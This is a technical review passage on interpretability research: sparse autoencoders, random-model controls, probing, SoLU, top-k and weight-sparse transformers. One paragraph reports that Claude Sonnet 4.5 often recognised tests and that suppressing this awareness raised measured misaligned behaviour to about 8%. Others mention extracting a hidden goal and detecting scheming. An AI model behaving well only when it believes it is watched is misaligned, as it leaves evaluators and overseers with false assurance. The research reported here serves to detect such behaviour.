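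For each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It then used each description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were ones on which that latent fired. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Another control, which replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models, which fits with Bricken and colleagues' finding that automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

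Even in a random transformer, the word "file" starts from the same vector each time it appears, and the random layers may preserve enough of that vector for an autoencoder to find it. This would produce single-token latents like those in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model. Such latents score highly because they are very easy to describe, but they reflect the text rather than anything the model learned. This would also explain why the readable latents disappear in the noise control, where fresh noise removes the consistent vector.

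To check this, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, counted over its strongest examples. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

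Trained and random models do differ, but the standard score doesn't measure the difference. A high average score therefore can't rule out that latents from trained models are artefacts, though the result doesn't show that they are. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running a random model as a comparison.

Comparisons between trained and random transformers may come out differently outside language. In earlier work on chess, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts in language tend to be rare in the text, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

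### Known concepts and unknown ones

Researchers can test whether latents help with a practical task without deciding which features are real. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The team expected a probe using a few clean latents to learn fewer accidental patterns from its training data, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) compared probes on autoencoder latents with an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe limited to one latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on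 chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These probes could use every dimension, yet they too did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations. The autoencoder evidently failed to reconstruct some of the relevant information, so choosing latents better would not have been enough.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on sparse autoencoder latents using more than 100 classification datasets. They examined conditions that should favour latents: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on latents outperformed standard methods on some datasets. To check whether this was due to chance, the researchers compared two toolkits, one with only standard methods and one that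 also included probes on latents, and used validation data to choose a method from each. Adding the latent probes gave no consistent improvement.

These are fair tests of whether latents beat a probe when someone already has labelled examples, which is the situation that suits a probe best. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend autoencoders for cases where the concept isn't known in advance. An autoencoder needs no labels and produces thousands of candidates to look through, whereas you can only train a probe for a concept you have already thought of.

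These failures matter less when researchers use the units to get ideas about what a model tracks. A unit that misses "short" is a poor detector of S words, but it would still suggest to a researcher that the model tracks first letters. The researcher could then collect examples and train a probe.

Google DeepMind's team came to much the same view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The paper's examples of successful discovery include finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and extracting a hidden goal. In the second example, some researchers trained a goal into a model, and others had to find it without knowing what it was. Exercises like this are valuable because researchers can score a discovery against a known answer.

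The case for using autoencoders for discovery, though, is less well tested than the case against using them for detection. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders could reveal mislabelled data and accidental patterns in a dataset, but that simple methods without an autoencoder could do about as well. Autoencoders therefore need to be compared with other methods for discovery as well as for detection.

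### Changed priorities at two laboratories

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then gave them lower priority in 2025. In its December 2025 account, the team regrets judging progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. Researchers kept improving that trade-off, but nobody knew how a lower but still nonzero error affected what the latents could be used for. The team learned more from practical tasks such as the probe comparison.

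One example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method, despite the hope that they would supply cleaner directions. The paper still describes them as a powerful tool for discovery, and its team remains interested in using them to look for evidence that a model is scheming. The team objects to how much effort the field was putting into them.

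Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Some work on autoencoders continued, including the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, a variant from Anthropic's fellows programme that appeared in the June *Circuits Updates* (2026).

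Google DeepMind's decision is stronger evidence against sparse decompositions than the one Lindsey explains, because it followed experiments in which autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate real incidents and the declining reliability of models' written reasoning, which would justify a change even if decomposition were going well.

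## Language models trained with few active units

A language model may represent a concept even if a sparse autoencoder has no latent for it. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by limiting how many units are active in the language model itself during training. The sparse units are then the ones the model computes with, so no second network has to approximate them. This limit doesn't guarantee that each unit has one meaning, as the four-feature example with cross-entropy showed, so researchers have to measure experimentally how much it helps.

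### Softmax linear units

An early attempt, at Anthropic, changed only the activation function. Many transformers then used GELU, which is close to $x_i\,\sigma(1.7x_i)$ for a neuron with weighted sum $x_i$. Each neuron's output depends only on its own sum. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid $\sigma$ with a softmax over the whole layer, which gives the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

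$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so if one neuron's sum rises, every other neuron's fraction falls. The table shows three examples for a layer of four neurons. The last column shows the effect of LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each number and divides the result by their standard deviation.

| Weighted sums | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
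|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.90, 0.02, 1.90, 0.02) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

SoLU leaves a pattern concentrated in one neuron almost unchanged but shrinks a pattern spread thinly over several. This should make the model more likely to represent a feature with its own neuron.

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU eliminated this drop. Models trained this way, with up to 50 billion parameters, each performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

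To test whether SoLU neurons were easier to interpret, three of the researchers read passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons met this standard, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. The interpretable neurons included three that fired on the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another that fired on numbers only when they counted people.

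In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. The raters saw only 60 neurons from each version, so a gap this size could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions, which suggests that competition between neurons caused only part of the gain.

### What the normalisation let through

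The raters saw activations from before the extra LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives its output. Before LayerNorm, the largest activation in the table's first row is ten times the largest in the last row, and afterwards it is less than twice as large. A model can therefore keep using weak, spread-out patterns that a person inspecting the neurons would ignore.

The algebra makes the same point. LayerNorm gives the same result if every number in its input is multiplied by the same positive constant, so the softmax's denominator cancels:

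$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

The shared denominator makes the neurons compete but has no effect on what the model computes. The exponential still gives large sums more weight, which may be why some features came to be represented by single neurons.

To check for hidden features, Elhage and colleagues examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the result is what one would expect if LayerNorm restores features that SoLU had suppressed.

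The researchers took these results as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU made superposition harder and recovered when LayerNorm made it possible again. But they had added LayerNorm to help with training, and it may have done that too.

SoLU's developers later became more pessimistic about their test, because strong activations are little evidence of whether a neuron has one meaning overall, especially in a model designed to make strong activations clean. SoLU models were still useful for testing other tools. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), for example, analysed a SoLU model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as SoLU's main limitation that hidden features can still pass through the normalisation.

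### Top-k in the residual stream

A top-k rule closes this route because it sets the losing values to exactly zero, and no amount of rescaling can bring them back. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied such a rule to the output of most layers of a transformer. If $\tau_k(x)$ is the $k$-th largest number in the layer's output $x$, the rule is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} f(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \ge \tau_k(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

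where $f$ is a function such as ReLU. With $k=2$ and ReLU, (3, −5, 1, 2) becomes (3, 0, 0, 2).

The paper calls these numbers neurons, but they are coordinates of the hidden state vector that the residual stream carries from layer to layer, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. An ordinary model's residual stream has no privileged basis, but the top-k rule creates one here because it treats each coordinate separately.

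The models follow the design of Meta's Llama, with 8, 16 or 24 layers and a hidden state of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers. The largest has about a billion parameters. In every layer except the last two, the top-k rule keeps 64 coordinates active, which is 6.25% of the narrower state and about 3% of the wider one. Each model was trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text, as was a dense model of the same width and depth.

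Training starts dense and becomes sparse gradually, a process called annealing. During it, a layer outputs a mixture of the two versions:

$$y = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(f(x)\odot \mathbf{1}_{\{x\ge\tau_k(x)\}}\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for winning coordinates and 0 for the rest. Winning coordinates keep their full value throughout training. Losing coordinates are scaled by $\alpha$, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training. Halfway through this period, a losing value of 0.6 becomes 0.3.

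Experiments on smaller models, with eight layers and a width of 1,024, show how these choices affect perplexity. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The dense model scored 14.67 on held-out text. The top-k model scored 16.13 with two dense layers at the end, 17.06 with one and 19.40 with none.

Increasing $k$ beyond 64 improved perplexity only slightly. Perplexity was 18.75 with $k=8$, 16.13 with $k=64$ and 15.81 with $k=512$. Even with $k=512$, which keeps half of the coordinates, the model was still clearly worse than the dense model. One possible reason is that the rule keeps the largest values, not the ones furthest from zero. In the example above, it discards −5 and keeps 2, whereas an ordinary model can use large negative coordinates.

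### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Takahashi and colleagues measured specialisation in two ways. The first was token entropy, which Heap and colleagues also used to measure how widely a latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Takahashi and colleagues calculated it over all of the text, not just a unit's strongest examples.

Suppose a selective coordinate has 90% of its activation on "work" and 10% on "job". With natural logarithms, its token entropy is 0.33. A generic coordinate whose activation is spread equally over 10,000 tokens has an entropy of 9.21. The maximum entropy for these models, with their vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, is 10.37.

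The researchers compared 24-layer models. In the dense model, average token entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first few layers, dropped sharply around layers 5 to 7, then rose to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the top-k models, it stayed between 6 and 7 until the last two layers, which have no top-k rule, and then rose steeply. The wider top-k model had lower entropy than the narrower one.

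An entropy between 6 and 7 is lower than the dense model's but still far from one word per coordinate. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. This entropy corresponds to activation spread evenly over 400 to 1,100 tokens if the logarithm is natural, or 64 to 128 tokens if it is base 2.

Semantic entropy is meant to show whether the tokens that activate a coordinate are related in meaning. The calculation has four steps:

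1. Select the tokens whose average activation is above a threshold, set at 70% of the 99.9th percentile of average activations.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of selected tokens.
3. Weight each pair by the product of the two tokens' frequencies.
4. Sort the similarities into 1,000 bins and compute the entropy of the weighted distribution, in bits.

The dense model scored 4.3 to 4.4 in every layer, and the top-k models 3.0 to 3.7 wherever the rule applied.

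However, this measures how varied the similarities are, not how high they are. The formula as written also pairs each token with itself, so for two equally common tokens, half of the weight falls on a similarity of 1 and half on the similarity between them. The score is therefore 1 bit whether the tokens are "work" and "job" or "work" and "lizard". With three equally common tokens, an unrelated set can even get a lower, and so better, score than a related one. The score is 0.92 if the similarities between different tokens all fall into the same bin near zero, but "work", "job" and "career" would score 1.97 if their similarities were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5.

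### What the lower entropy shows

A top-k rule can lower both token entropy and semantic entropy without changing which tokens activate a coordinate most strongly. Suppose a coordinate's activation is always 4 on one token, 3 on a second, 2 on a third and 1 on a fourth, and the tokens are equally common. Its token entropy is 1.28. If a cutoff removes everything below 2.5, only the first two tokens remain and the entropy falls to 0.68. Semantic entropy can also fall, because fewer tokens above the cutoff leave fewer different similarities to count.

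The sharp rise in the last two layers fits this explanation, although Takahashi and colleagues suggest that these layers bring information back together. The effect isn't entirely automatic, because a coordinate that was active on a random 6% of positions would have about the same token entropy as one that was always on. Applying the top-k rule to the dense model's activations after training and measuring their entropy again could separate the effect of the rule itself from the effect of training with it, but the paper doesn't report this control.

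The dense model's stream coordinates are also a weak baseline, because almost any method that gives stream coordinates a role should beat them. Comparisons with the dense model's MLP neurons, or with an autoencoder trained on its activations, would be more informative. Token entropy also assumes that activations are never negative, but a dense model's stream has negative values, and the paper's definition doesn't cover them.

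Even a truly low token entropy would not show that a coordinate represents a concept. A coordinate that fires only on "work", in phrases like "work of art", "it doesn't work" and "late for work", has zero entropy but may only indicate which token is present. A good detector of French would fire on thousands of different tokens and have high entropy. Low entropy that doesn't rise from layer to layer isn't a sign of abstract concepts either, since Heap and colleagues saw that pattern in latents from random transformers.

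### The "work" coordinate

Takahashi and colleagues tested whether single coordinates affect the output. They chose several coordinates with low semantic entropy and labelled each by hand, based on the tokens that activated it most. They then added a constant, typically between 5 and 30, to one coordinate at every position while the model continued the prompt "Once upon a time,".

Without steering, the model began a story about two brothers. Raising coordinate 894 in layer 22, labelled "work", produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and an engine "being driven" by various things. Raising a coordinate labelled "number" produced a broken string of number words. One labelled "history" produced a passage about the Romans and Greeks, and one labelled "science" produced a story about scientists.

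The outputs clearly changed, and three of the four fit their labels well. The "work" passage is more about machinery than jobs, so the label may be too broad or wrong. The evidence is one passage per coordinate, with no count of how often steering succeeds and no comparison with randomly chosen coordinates. The "number" example also shows that a large push can make the model incoherent.

The researchers also traced the "work" coordinate, number 894, through training. This is easy in a top-k model because 894 is the same coordinate in every layer and every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), whereas autoencoders trained on different checkpoints don't share a numbering. For roughly the first 1,000 of 20,000 steps, coordinate 894 responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers. Later it did so in nearly all layers. In layer 22 as a whole, the lower end of the range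 of both entropies fell during training, so the most selective coordinates became more selective.

One early layer could have set coordinate 894 for all the later ones, because the residual stream carries a value forward unless a later layer changes it or the top-k rule removes it. The spread across layers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each layer learned about work separately. The timing is also hard to interpret, because annealing lasted for the first 4,000 steps. At step 1,000, coordinates outside the top k still passed through at 75% of their strength, so some of the later change may come from the top-k rule becoming stricter rather than from the model learning a concept.

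### What the sparsity cost

Takahashi and colleagues write that their sparse models' accuracy on standard tests was largely on par with that of the dense models, but their results for 24-layer models don't support this. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with perplexity on held-out text in the last row.

| Test | Guessing | Dense, width 1,024 | Top-k, width 1,024 | Dense, width 2,048 | Top-k, width 2,048 |
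|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 56.3 | 30.5 | 64.1 | 32.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 24.1 | 22.6 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 32.1 | 26.0 | 37.5 | 27.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 53.2 | 52.3 |
| LAMBADA | near 0 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 38.8 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity | | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the dense models scored far above chance and the top-k models only a little above it. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the narrower top-k model scored barely above chance. The dense and top-k models had similar scores on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, mainly because the dense models were also close to chance. The best evidence for the top-k models comes from LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The narrower top-k model did slightly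 better than its dense counterpart on this test, and the wider one did somewhat worse.

Perplexity on held-out text doesn't show all of the damage. The wider top-k model had about the same perplexity as the narrower dense one (11.63 against 11.76), but it scored 24 points lower on ARC-Easy and had a worse perplexity on Wikipedia text (21.98 against 15.99).

The accuracy figures from the smaller experiments need particular caution. Those for $k=8$ and $k=64$ are identical on all six tests, as are those for $k=128$ and the dense model, although the perplexities differ. The identical figures are probably copying errors.

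In a later, shorter Japanese paper also titled *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) compared a top-k model of width 3,072 with a dense one of width 1,024. With 24 layers, the top-k model scored 47.1% on ARC-Easy versus 57.4% for the dense model, and 36.7% versus 37.4% on HellaSwag. Its average over six tests was 36.4% versus 37.7%.

The same paper lists "perplexities" of 2.246 for the top-k model and 2.465 for the dense one. These appear to be the logarithms of perplexity, because $e^{2.465}$ is 11.76, the dense model's score in the earlier paper. If so, the top-k model's perplexity is about 9.45. That is better than the score of the dense model, which is a third as wide, but slightly worse than the 9.33 that the earlier paper reports for a dense model of width 2,048. Extra width can therefore make up for much of the performance lost to sparsity, but a comparison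 with a much narrower model doesn't show how large that loss is.

### Top-k on MLP neurons

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments, but Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran a closely related test on actual MLP neurons. They trained five-layer models with a 256-dimensional residual stream on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer applies ReLU and then keeps only the $k$ largest activations. In the main model, eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer (about 0.1%) are active on a given token.

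The researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 neurons from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use the description to judge whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples. The neuron was active in half of them, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
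| Dense, with the same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, with the same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

This is much better evidence than the entropy comparison, because the baseline also consists of MLP neurons and one of the dense models has the same width. Widening the model alone improves the score a little, and limiting activity improves it much more. The researchers inspected 20 random neurons across a range of activation strengths and found a specific concept for each. One fired on planning verbs such as "brainstorm", and another on the moral at the end of a story.

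Interventions gave some support to such labels. For a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat". Pushing one of them, a neuron for hunger, strongly in the opposite direction made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities and fitted a formula to their losses:

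$$L \approx 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, k^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by the width of the stream. According to the formula, going from 64 active neurons to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and a layer about 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. This is the cost of making a sparse model sparser, though. Compared with a dense model, the cost is larger, since the main sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss. Extreme settings also waste neurons. With 16,384 per layer and eight active, 22.9% were dead, even though the training procedure regularly restarted inactive ones. In the main model only 3.5% were dead.

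These models also allow a direct test of superposition. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron responded to. One dense neuron responded to body parts after "own"; verbs after "they"; "again" or "in" after "together"; and expressions of time after "upon". Training minimised squared error, not cross-entropy, so a shortage of neurons is the most likely cause of this mixing. The result shows that compressing a wide sparse layer produces polysemantic neurons, but not that the layers of ordinary models are compressed in this way, which Linsefors disputes.

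A model with readable neurons can also be used to test whether sparse autoencoders find the units that produced a layer's output. Each output of a sparse layer is the sum of eight known vectors. The researchers trained an autoencoder on these outputs with the correct number of latents and of active latents. On average, the true vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest vector in the autoencoder's dictionary. A transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Even under favorable conditions, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the units that produced them.

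These results all come from one very small model trained only on children's stories. The neurons may be easy to describe partly because the stories contain few abstract ideas.

### Larger sparse models

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built activation sparsity into models of 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before each MLP layer, their ParityTransformer replaces the incoming vector with a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The model computes each direction from its index number instead of learning it, using a fixed rule that keeps every pair nearly at right angles. This saves the memory that a learned dictionary would need. The researchers hypothesize that any such dictionary will work, because the model can learn to use whatever directions it is given.

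The MLP layer receives only this sparse code, so features can't bypass it as they did in SoLU. The bottleneck doesn't apply to attention layers, and early experiments with a bottleneck before attention gave less interpretable results.

The sparse models needed 6.7 to 9.4 times as many training tokens as dense models to reach a similar loss, and each token took longer to process. Mack and colleagues estimated that training a sparse model took 8 to 14 times as long overall.

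The researchers compared the sparse codes with autoencoders trained on dense models of similar loss. The sparse codes showed almost no feature absorption and were slightly better at detecting known concepts using only a few units. Changing the model's answer also took fewer edits on three standard tasks. But automated descriptions of the units were less accurate, scoring 0.796, compared with 0.859 for a top-k autoencoder and 0.891 for a Matryoshka one. The researchers also found that a unit's positive and negative activations usually had unrelated meanings, so they counted each side as a separate feature.

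Activation sparsity can reduce performance much less when it is less extreme. In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemma 2 recipe to train a model in which about 8% of MLP neurons are active on each token. The model selects neurons using a cutoff estimated from the mean and standard deviation of their scores, which avoids sorting them. For 8%, the cutoff is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The model came close to Gemma 2 on standard tests with 2.5 times less computation per token, though part of that saving came from a limit on attention.

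The 8% limit was meant to improve efficiency, and the paper doesn't test whether it made the neurons easier to interpret. The limit may not be strict enough to change them much, since Tigges and colleagues were able to impose a similar one on an ordinary model after training with little loss in performance.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, went much further and still improved perplexity for a given amount of computation. In the largest models, which have up to 4 billion parameters, each token uses less than 0.1% of the parameters in the layers that replace the MLPs. A gating network picks a few neurons from a very large pool, and the layer adds up their outputs:

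$$\sum_{i:\,g_i \neq 0} g_i\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot z)\;w_{\text{out},i}$$

Here $z$ is the layer's input and $g_i$ is the weight that the gating network gives neuron $i$. The neurons have no activation function of their own, and adding one made perplexity worse.

To interpret the layers, Schug trained a small model on TinyStories and compared the whole pattern of gate weights on different tokens. The pattern for a character's name resembled those for other names, and the pattern for "dog" resembled those for other animals. For "wore", even the closest patterns came from tokens with no apparent connection. These results concern groups of neurons active together, and the individual neurons may still be polysemantic.

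## Sparse weights and sparse routing

Even when only a few neurons are active at once, each neuron can still have many connections. Weight-sparse training removes most of these connections. Mixture-of-experts models keep them but send each token to only a few blocks of neurons.

### Why few connections might help

In a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, an ordinary neuron has 2,048 input weights and 2,048 output weights. If it had only four of each, it could respond to only four coordinates and directly change four, so a person could check all eight connections.

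The limit also affects how a model stores concepts. Every neuron that uses a concept may need ten input weights if the concept is spread over ten coordinates, but only one if the concept has its own coordinate. A model limited to few weights therefore does better to give each concept its own coordinate.

Activation sparsity does not rule out interference weights, which connect unrelated features and can occur when features overlap. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short note on OpenAI's work, describes weight sparsity as a simple way to be sure that a model has none.

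Few connections still don't guarantee one meaning. Four inputs could bring in four unrelated concepts, and a single coordinate could carry several.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. Most of the models have eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest-magnitude weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to be kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

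The models also limit activations mildly, keeping only the largest quarter at each point in the network, so weight sparsity isn't the only influence on the results. Tightening this limit eventually made the models worse for a given level of interpretability.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. One is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because adding to each requires different code.

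For each task, they pruned the model to find a small circuit that could do the job:

1. Treat each neuron, each attention channel, and each place where a layer reads or writes a stream coordinate as a node. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.
2. Give every node an on/off switch. A node that is off always outputs its average activation over the training text.
3. Train the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes that are on.
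4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts over the 20 tasks, and lower is better. Two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges would score 100 rather than their arithmetic mean of 505, so one huge circuit doesn't dominate the score.

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, so the full model depends on those nodes.

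Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, since those weights could be placed in more positions. However, interpretability was hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### How the model closes a string

A small circuit can still be incomprehensible, so Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, working out what every part did. The simplest, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes Python strings, which must end with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened them.

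1. In the first MLP layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. The layer writes to two stream coordinates. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it gives the type.
2. Later, an attention head compares a query from the last token with a key from each earlier token. The key comes from the detector coordinate and the query is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark.
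3. The head copies the type coordinate from the opening mark to the last token.
4. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) describe one of the two neurons as firing on double marks and the other as firing on single marks. Adding their outputs would give the detector, and subtracting one from the other would give the type. The table shows how this could work in a ten-token prompt if each neuron outputs 2 on its own kind of mark and the query is 3.

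| Token | Double neuron | Single neuron | Detector | Type | Attention score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 97.8% |
| Each of the other nine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

The head passes on 0.978 × 2 ≈ 1.96. If the string had opened with a single mark, it would pass on −1.96.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the model uses nine of them to close strings. The others may serve other purposes. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on all kinds of training text, only some had exactly one meaning.

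A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and the model uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake. These predictions are stronger evidence for the account than the circuit's small size, because they held for the model before pruning.

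This circuit would have been harder to find without knowing the task. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on SimpleStories, a collection of short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three English tasks. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

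Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to predict "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. Pruning can evidently produce behaviour that the full model doesn't have, because switching off the right nodes changes what the remaining ones do.

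Some nodes also changed roles. One responded negatively to female names in the pruned model but positively to male names in the original.

Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits did this, and almost always failed when both people had the same gender. The full model put an average probability of 81% on the right answer in those cases, so it must have been using another method.

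The criticism applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set pruned nodes to zero instead of to their average values. Using zero made the circuits smaller, but Drori later suspected that it also made them less faithful. When pruned nodes were set to their averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising.

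### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because their nonzero weights are scattered, and chips like the Nvidia H100 are much faster on dense blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion outside them. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

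They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewards accurate translation and matching the dense model's predictions when a run starts in one model and switches to the other partway through.

To test the bridges, the researchers changed one node in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations. Changing a node for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing a node that marks lines ending in a colon also had the expected effect, but a weaker one.

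These two examples show that the sparse model's nodes can correspond to directions the dense model uses, but not that both models compute the answer the same way. They also come from a dense model with only four layers. Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the neurons of ordinary models, so they don't need a second model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study when a single nonzero weight matters across all the kinds of text the model was built for, without pruning the model for a particular task. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have Gemini 3 Flash write 100 short Python functions meant to describe those places. For example, a function might return "true" whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

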